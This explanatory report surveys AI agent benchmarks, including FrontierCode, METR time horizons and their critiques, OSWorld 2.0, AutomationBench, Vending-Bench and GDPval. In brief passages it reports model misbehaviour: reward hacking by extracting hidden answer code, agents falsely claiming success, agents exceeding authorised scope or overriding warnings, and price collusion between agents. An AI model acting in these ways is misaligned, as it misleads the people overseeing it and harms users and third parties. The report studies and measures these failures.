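| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 wrote the most working solutions and the fewest well-designed ones, so a team that looked only at test results would have picked the model whose code needed the most rework. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better on a revised version of the benchmark three weeks later, tying with Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 at 33 tasteful solutions each, or 34.7%. Part of the improvement came from the revision, which also raised Opus 4.8's score from 25.0% to 30.5%. Snorkel AI (2026) found that the three leaders often succeeded on different tasks. At least one of them solved 55 tasks, but only 13 were solved by all three.

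FrontierCode is designed to test whether a project's maintainers would merge a model's code. Its developer, the AI company Cognition, had more than 20 maintainers write tasks from their own projects and define what they would merge. They spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and weighted criteria cover the maintainers' other requirements. Some criteria are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. In version 2.0, which has 132 tasks, a language model applies the criteria.

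Scores are much lower under the stricter standard. Fable 5, which scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, got 29.3% on the original FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains in coding and science*. On version 2.0, Anthropic reports 32.4% for Fable 5.1, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Good results no longer require the most expensive model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Sol within half a point of Astra on this benchmark at about a fifth of the cost.

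Fable's FrontierCode score rose by almost 17 points between two versions, which shows that models are quickly getting better at writing code that meets maintainers' standards. Because FrontierCode combines working code and good code in one score, the increase doesn't show whether the gap between them has narrowed, and both may have improved together. The best score in Anthropic's comparison is still below half.

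### Why software advanced first, and what remains weak

Programming suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because once someone has written the tests, a developer can grade thousands of attempts with almost no extra work. Programmers have also left an enormous public record of finished code, bug descriptions, the changes that fixed the bugs and the tests that confirmed the fixes, so each repair can become a training exercise. An agent can catch many of its own mistakes by running tests while it works, as in the web-shop repair.

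Frontier systems succeed at nearly all common, well-defined jobs. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report on the website of Ruby on Rails, a web-development framework, that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on 21 typical tasks. The median run took 5.4 minutes, and all 63 runs cost $75 in total.

The same account may also explain why some parts of the job lag behind. Models get less practice on very large programs because each attempt is so expensive. The price of MirrorCode's 19-day run would pay for more than 800 attempts at a $3 repair. Poor design usually causes problems months later, when someone has to change the code, and tests run on the day of delivery can't measure that. LibraryDesignBench tries to get closer to measuring this by checking whether other agents can use the software libraries a model designs. The best model on Snorkel AI's list, Opus 5.5, passes 48.9% of the time.

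Difficulty with unclear requirements is the hardest weakness to measure. A hidden test is fair only if the instructions determine the right result, which is why Scale AI had people clarify the requests in SWE-Bench Pro. If a shop's owner asks for "a simpler checkout", a programmer has to find out whether customers are giving up at the address form or the payment page, and perhaps talk the owner out of the idea. Many programs could meet the request well, and the others would fail a test written for one of them.

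## Measuring ability by the length of task completed

METR's time horizons measure AI ability in hours of skilled human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the main one, the 50% horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. Time horizons are easier to picture than a score of 49% on a coding benchmark, which doesn't show whether a system can handle an afternoon's work or a month's.

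### How METR calculates a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the collection METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and looking up a fact takes about four minutes. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them all in an hour.

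METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It usually collects about four attempts per task, discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that METR lacked usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

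METR then runs the agent six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a person needs. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve for its capabilities index, but it infers each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight to 16.

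Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours, which is close to METR's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 1 to 1 on 16-hour tasks. The odds fall by a factor of four over two doublings of task length, so each doubling halves them. With time in hours, β is 0.69 and α is 2.77, and these two numbers determine the rest of the curve.

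| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent in this example still has a one-in-five chance of completing a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, and it fails about one time in 17 on tasks that take a person an hour. The numbers at either end are only as reliable as the curve, and METR had very few tasks long enough to test the bottom row.

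### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In early 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1. It removed or repaired tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of several models, with these results in minutes.

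| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

With the new tasks, older models scored lower than before and newer ones higher, which made progress look faster even though the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the trend depends partly on which tasks it chooses.

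METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, which means it repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks and runs, fits the curve to each sample and records how much the horizon varies. When an agent can do nearly all the tasks, its horizon depends on a few hard ones, and leaving out one or two can change the result a great deal.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from five hours to 66, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 long tasks at least sometimes and four of them reliably, leaving only five that it never solved. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

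METR responded with a set of longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used these tasks in November and found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. They also compared models directly with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually did as well or better.

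The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means a tenfold increase each year. It falls between the 89 and 131 days that METR got from Time Horizon 1.1. Earlier in 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about the same rate and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. There is no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

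Calculating directly from the one-hour and 27-hour figures gives a slower rate of about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. But METR measured the two figures on different tasks, so the result reflects both progress and the change in tasks.

### What a horizon does not measure

The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a person, not how long an agent can work. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than a person, partly because they often write working code in one go and look up less. An agent can also run for days without making progress, so a long run is not evidence of a long horizon.

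An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people METR timed to new hires or freelance contractors, who understand the field but have never seen the project. An employee who wrote the code last year may finish in one hour what takes a newcomer eight. If an agent completes that task with the same instructions as the newcomer, it may save the employee only an hour.

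The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace, although enthusiasts and people worried about AI have used it to support sweeping predictions. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing work that no program can score. Even if a system could do every software task of a given length, people would still have to do those parts.

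A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that an agent always succeeds on half the tasks of that length, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR checked this for GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, around the model's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

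This limits how much running the agent again can improve its results. If GPT-5 has an even chance on each task in the inconsistent third, a second attempt at every task would raise the share it solves at least once from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if it had an even chance on every task. With more attempts, GPT-5 could reach at most about two-thirds, because it can't do the rest.

### Criticisms and METR's replies

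Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he draws much of his evidence from METR's own paper. Every task must be one a program can score. None involves working with or against other agents, and there are few in which a limited resource must be used carefully or a single mistake has serious consequences. Witkin notes that no model in the original study had a success rate above 30% on the messiest half of the tasks.

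METR accepts most of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Similarly, maintainers rejected about half of the AI code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter.

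Witkin is right that a model's horizon isn't the length of job an employer could hand over to it, but he goes too far when he concludes that the measure is nearly meaningless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the best models of November 2026 both had the advantage of clean tasks, and the newer models can complete much longer ones. It is unclear how much of that gain carries over to messy work.

Witkin also objects to the human completion times, which he says come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 were timed with people, and the rest had estimated times. How long a task takes can also depend heavily on who does it. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the example of speeding up code with graphics chips, where someone who knew the codebase might be faster and someone new to such chips would be slower.

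METR replies that its contractors are skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It also says its task times are probably longer than an expert would need in an everyday job, because the contractors start without context. This reply addresses doubts about the contractors' competence, but not the complaint that there are too few of them.

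*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to estimate how much errors in the human task times could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

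The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount also multiplies every horizon by that amount. Horizons estimated at one hour and 16 hours might actually be half an hour and eight hours, but they would still be four doublings apart. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

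Human time may also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

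In March 2026, before that analysis appeared, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) judged that allowing for such differences would probably not move METR's estimates outside their existing intervals, though it called the effect unclear. Even if that is right, equal multiples of time don't mean equal gains in ability. This mostly affects the early part of the trend, when the best models had horizons of a few minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost in step with the logarithm of human time, at least on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks.

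Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, objects to the 50% standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responded to alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's result by arguing that success half the time is a low bar and that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI. He accepts that Mythos could do nearly all of METR's tasks by the 50% standard, but says it had plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. There were no measurements at 95% or 99%.

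METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 99%. METR also says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Public figures are consistent with the 50% and 80% horizons following similar trends. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), and Mythos Preview's was about four hours the following spring.

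The second part is still an expectation. In the worked example, the curve gives a 95% horizon of 51 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than 10 minutes, compared with 16 hours at 50%. The shorter horizons are more relevant to a company that wants to run an agent without checking its work, but they also have the weakest evidence behind them. When someone will check the result and a failed run has minor consequences, the 50% figure is more useful than Marcus allows.

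Cheating by models is another problem for these measurements, though the critics did not emphasise it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Timing humans more accurately would not remove this uncertainty, because it concerns what the agent did.

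### Other domains and work that is hard to score

Horizons outside software can be much longer or shorter. METR examined several other domains and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a system's horizon is 27 hours in one kind of work and 100 times shorter in another, the shorter horizon is about 16 minutes.

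*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity, the skills used to break into computer systems. In June 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. At that time, METR estimated o3's horizon on METR's own tasks at about an hour and a half, 15 times as long. Some of that gap may come from the measurements, since Peters gave models a single attempt and had to estimate how long many of the tasks take humans.

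Studies also differ in how they determine human completion times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons for unusual machine-learning exercises, using a language model's estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI help. For some of its machine-learning tasks, METR timed people who were allowed to use language models. This help shortens the human times, which lowers the horizon calculated for the same AI system. Growth rates are therefore easier to compare across domains than the horizons themselves.

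Nobody can calculate a horizon this way for work that a program cannot mark as a success or failure. METR included such tasks in its November study because it wants to know whether AI could automate AI research, which involves deciding what to study as well as writing code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

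Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. This is consistent with the failure on evaluation design, since a design can get much better and still not be good enough to use. The judges were also METR staff who design evaluations professionally, so they probably set a high standard. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that benchmarks overstate AI's practical effects, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

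## Planning and tool use over many steps

A job that takes a person several hours usually consists of dozens or hundreds of smaller actions. To plan them, an agent has to break the goal into parts and put the parts in a workable order. As it works, it has to keep track of what has changed, notice mistakes and revise the rest of the plan.

One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a computer-use benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read a guide to an old reimbursement website, find the right amounts in messy receipts, match them to emails and bank records, and look up the employee's details in an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence conflicts, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting the claim.

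### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing 100 steps is 37% (0.99^100). For 300 steps, the chance is 5%.

If the agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. The chance of completing a task then rises to about 90% for 100 steps and 74% for 300 steps.

This calculation assumes that every step matters and that steps fail independently. In practice, many wrong clicks do no harm, while misreading one rule at the start can make every later step wrong. OSWorld 2.0 grades each task on about 27 checkpoints, and the best agent in the June 2026 paper earned 54.8% of the credit. If it had a 54.8% chance of passing each checkpoint, independent of the others, it would finish about one task in 11 million. It finished 20.6% of tasks, so its errors were heavily concentrated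 in certain tasks.

### One success or success every time

An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.3⁵), but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times (0.7⁵). Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of tries. One success is enough when an agent is looking for a proof, but an agent that pays a company's invoices has to get every one right.

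These figures also assume that attempts are independent. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others, which brings the two measures closer. On SRE-Bench, where models work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 96% within four.

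Repeated attempts use the same model, instructions and tools, so a gap in the model's knowledge or a misreading of the task is likely to recur. More attempts help most when failures come from random errors. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in the set in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

### Using ordinary programs

The original OSWorld benchmark tested models on computer tasks that typically took a person about two minutes. When it was released, people completed 72.4% of the tasks they tried and the best model completed 12.2%, according to systems-analysis.ru. Several developers now report above-human scores on a corrected version, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026).

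OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It uses custom-built copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so that a program can inspect the results of the agent's actions. Some tasks send the agent new messages while it works. Others provide a simulated user who can answer questions, which tests whether the agent asks when it should. Two people completed each task to confirm that it was possible.

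In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% for about a third of that cost. Both earned around half the available credit, so they usually got well into a task without finishing it. On tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and the older Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24%. No model in the comparison finished a task that takes a person longer than 163 minutes.

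GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in September, at about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulated timings. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Both scores cover only tasks that work without internet access, and they include partial credit, so 72.6% is not the share of tasks Astra finished. Partial credit is also a poor guide to that share. In June, Opus 4.8 earned only about five points more credit than GPT-5.5 but finished over 50% more tasks. The chart in Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* counts only tasks that pass every checkpoint, so it is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole job.

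Some short tasks were also hard for agents. In the June study, 44% of the tasks that people can do in under 30 minutes were hard for the agents, and only 11% were easy. In one hard task, a pop-up moves around a travel website. The agent works from screenshots, so the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. How long a task takes people therefore predicts agents' success less well here than in software.

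### Following a company's rules

Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, built *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) to test AI agents on office workflows. An agent must carry out a single instruction across simulated versions of 47 applications. It has to find the right commands itself and can't ask questions. A program then checks the final records and messages, and the agent gets credit only if every check passes.

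In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three deals with nearly identical names. One spreadsheet lists an old and a new exchange rate, and another lists the customer's old and current tiers. An email gives the rules for whom to notify, which also require a message to the support team because the customer's parent company has an urgent open complaint. An agent that uses the old tier will notify the wrong team and fail.

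No model reached 10% on the benchmark in April 2026. Even Haiku, a small model, scored 97% on simple workflows with explicit instructions, so the individual operations were not the main difficulty. When Shepard and Salimans added hints about which commands to use, small models completed about 80% to 100% of the real tasks. The low scores were partly by design, because the tasks were based on workflows that Zapier's customers had complained about and were made harder if models solved them too easily.

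By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 41.4%. In Zapier's latest results, the best model in each business area scores between 43% (human resources) and 68% (marketing and operations). Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Astra 69% on its own version of the test, which gives credit for each objective an agent completes but scores a task zero if the agent does something prohibited. Zapier's all-or-nothing rule probably explains much of the difference. It fails a workflow that is mostly right, and such a workflow can still send a customer's details to the wrong team.

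The τ-bench tests cover customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and has to follow company policy even if the customer wants something else. Each task stays within one application, so it requires less coordination than an AutomationBench task. Artificial Analysis now lists the telecom and banking versions of τ-bench as legacy tests and includes AutomationBench in its current index.

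### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can plan in turn-based games when it has to work out the rules, the controls and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it.

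GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, but only 62.7% with a plainer scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the higher-scoring setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan its moves. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even on games they could solve. thezvi reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100%.

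This is strong evidence that a frontier model can work out new rules from experience, an ability many people thought AI basically lacked. But the games are easier than office work in other ways, because nothing happens until the player acts, and the rules and goal are fixed. In the expense claim, new information arrives during the work, and only the user can settle some of the questions.

### Running a business and working in teams

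Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. A model's score is its average final balance over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, and says the top models make only a small fraction of that. The human figure is an estimate of what is possible, so it doesn't show that typical people would do better than the models.

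Andon Labs also ran a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 operated competing machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competition changes how much each machine can earn, so that balance can't be compared directly with $63,000. The results show that agents in a long simulation can make agreements nobody asked for, including minimum-price agreements, which competition law often forbids.

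Using a second agent as a supervisor doesn't necessarily prevent bad decisions, because the supervisor can also make mistakes. Futurism describes an experiment in a newspaper's offices where one AI agent ran a real vending kiosk and another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and lost its money after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. This was a single trial with older models.

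Teams could still help if their members fail on different tasks. In the April AutomationBench results, Opus 4.7 solved 9.9% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9.6%, but about 70% of each model's successes were on tasks the other failed. Together they solved nearly 17%. But a team would need a way to identify the correct result, and the models' own reports were little help because most failed runs ended with a claim of success.

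Anthropic's prototype operating system shows that more than 1,000 agents can contribute to one working product. There was no comparison run with a single agent on the same budget, so it's unclear how much using many agents improved the result. The main benefit may have been saving time, because agents could write and test different parts at once.

### Steering a robot

Language models have helped plan robots' actions since at least 2022. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a Google system from that year in which a model identified getting a rag as the first step in cleaning up a spill. Newer tests also require the model to carry out the plan.

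Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models direct a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The model directs the robot by writing code, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

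GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 episodes, the most of the nine models tested, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages in their way. Astra also excelled at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If it completed all 40 episodes of those four tasks, it completed 21 of the other 60. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack.

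Grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers. A model can plan a task like laundry sensibly and still fail to pick up the first item. Anthropic likewise found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do better when they supervise a controller trained for movement.

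How a model is connected to a robot can affect performance as much as the model itself. In a separate experiment described by Laurente-Ticong, Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. New control software let it send several commands without waiting for a new model response before each one. It went from succeeding in five of ten attempts to succeeding in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but the time saved is large. Slow responses also cause problems in on-screen tasks, as in the case of the moving pop-up.

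### What has improved since 2025 and what still goes wrong

Frontier models no longer have major trouble finding and clicking the right item on a screen. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items in screenshots of professional software. Models have also improved at short computer tasks and simple workflows. The remaining failures more often involve the job as a whole than its individual steps.

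Agents still lose track of information. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must produce a spreadsheet of approved purchases while chat messages change the budget and approval rules. Opus 4.7 missed one of the approvals. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. OpenAI reports that earlier models sometimes treated a user's follow-up message as a new goal and dropped the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra is better at combining the two. Astra can also keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, so it depends less on summaries that may omit an important detail.

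Declaring success too early is another common failure. In the April AutomationBench study, 72% of Opus 4.7's failed runs ended with a claim of success, compared with 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a typical case, an agent processed only some of its 12 emails but reported that it had handled them all. Newer models fail less often on this benchmark, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether they report their remaining failures more accurately. The media company Every found that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped too soon when asked to build complete software products, according to thezvi.

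Better checking would help with both problems, and agents did little of it in the OSWorld 2.0 study. Many runs ended with mistakes that a final check against the instructions could have found. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing errors, though this doesn't measure the share of errors caught, since a repair can be quick. Agents can also persist with a bad plan when someone points out its flaws. R&D World describes six-day research projects in which agents competently ran experiments and wrote papers, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' feedback.

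Doing more than the user asked is harder to assess, because some shortcuts are harmless. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their OSWorld 2.0 runs, which may only have saved time. But in one run, an agent repeatedly shut down a word processor and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents. Another agent downloaded 372 megabytes of audio when the computer had only about 398 megabytes free.

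OpenAI has tested whether models stay within their permitted scope when a computer-security task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when run without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Drawing largely on users' experiences, thezvi says "mission creep" is common in the later GPT-6.2 Astra. A model may respect an explicit security boundary and still add work that nobody wanted, so both findings can be true.

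## Written analysis and office work graded by experts

Much office work produces a document, such as a quote for a customer, a summary of a long inquiry or a memo on whether to buy a company. A program can check whether the figures in a memo add up, but not whether it answers the client's question. Testers therefore need a judge, and scores depend heavily on what testers ask the judge to decide.

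### How to grade a document

In a blind comparison, an expert reads a request and two unlabelled pieces of work, usually one from a professional and one from a model, and picks the better one. The expert can reward qualities that nobody thought to specify, such as a table that a manager can read at a glance. But a model can win just because the professional did a poor job, and an attractive layout can distract the expert from a wrong number.

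A rubric is a list of requirements, for example that a memo uses this year's prices and warns that a lease is about to expire. It sets a fixed standard and shows where a document fell short. But it doesn't measure anything its author left out, so a document can meet every requirement and still be tedious to read.

A language model can do either kind of grading faster and more cheaply than a person. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model to imitate expert graders. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71%. The model was nearly as good as a second expert, but that is a modest standard because the experts disagreed so often.

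Models can also learn to please such graders. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If this one reviewer's impression is right, it is another case of reward hacking.

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to test models on a broad sample of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. OpenAI published 220 of them, which take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

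Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote from a price spreadsheet and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a detective agency combines two field investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim.

Each model attempted each published task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's product. Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The experts rated 47.6% of its products as good as the professional's or better. It did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

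To find out how serious the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review cases in which GPT-5 had lost. In about half of the ratings, these experts judged its work usable but weaker than the professional's. In another 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% for catastrophic errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, they preferred GPT-5's version.

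The same study estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first and redoing the job if the result wasn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, while a professional working alone took 404. Reviewing the model's work took another 109 minutes, and the model beat the professional on 39% of tasks. If the professional redoes every task the model doesn't win, the expected time is 360 minutes per task, so a model that worked 90 times as fast as a person made the whole job only 12% faster. Even if the model won every time, the job would take 113.5 minutes because someone would still have to review the result. The estimate counts every tie as a failure, which understates the model's benefit, but it also ignores the harm from any catastrophic mistake the reviewer misses.

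Models have improved a great deal since then, but the newer results compare them with each other, not with professionals. Artificial Analysis gives models GDPval tasks, web access and a command line, then compares the work they produce. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026) reports ratings of 1,890 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,769 for GPT-5.5 in early July. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and a 121-point lead means Opus 4.8 is expected to win about 67% of comparisons with GPT-5.5.

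OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while generating 22% fewer tokens.

The original tasks make it too easy to work out the context, which is part of office work, because the prompts supply nearly all of it. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find certain data, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the missing context.

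### Long documents and scattered files

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each accept about a million tokens of input, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. That is enough for several long novels, but a model may still miss an important sentence even when all the files fit.

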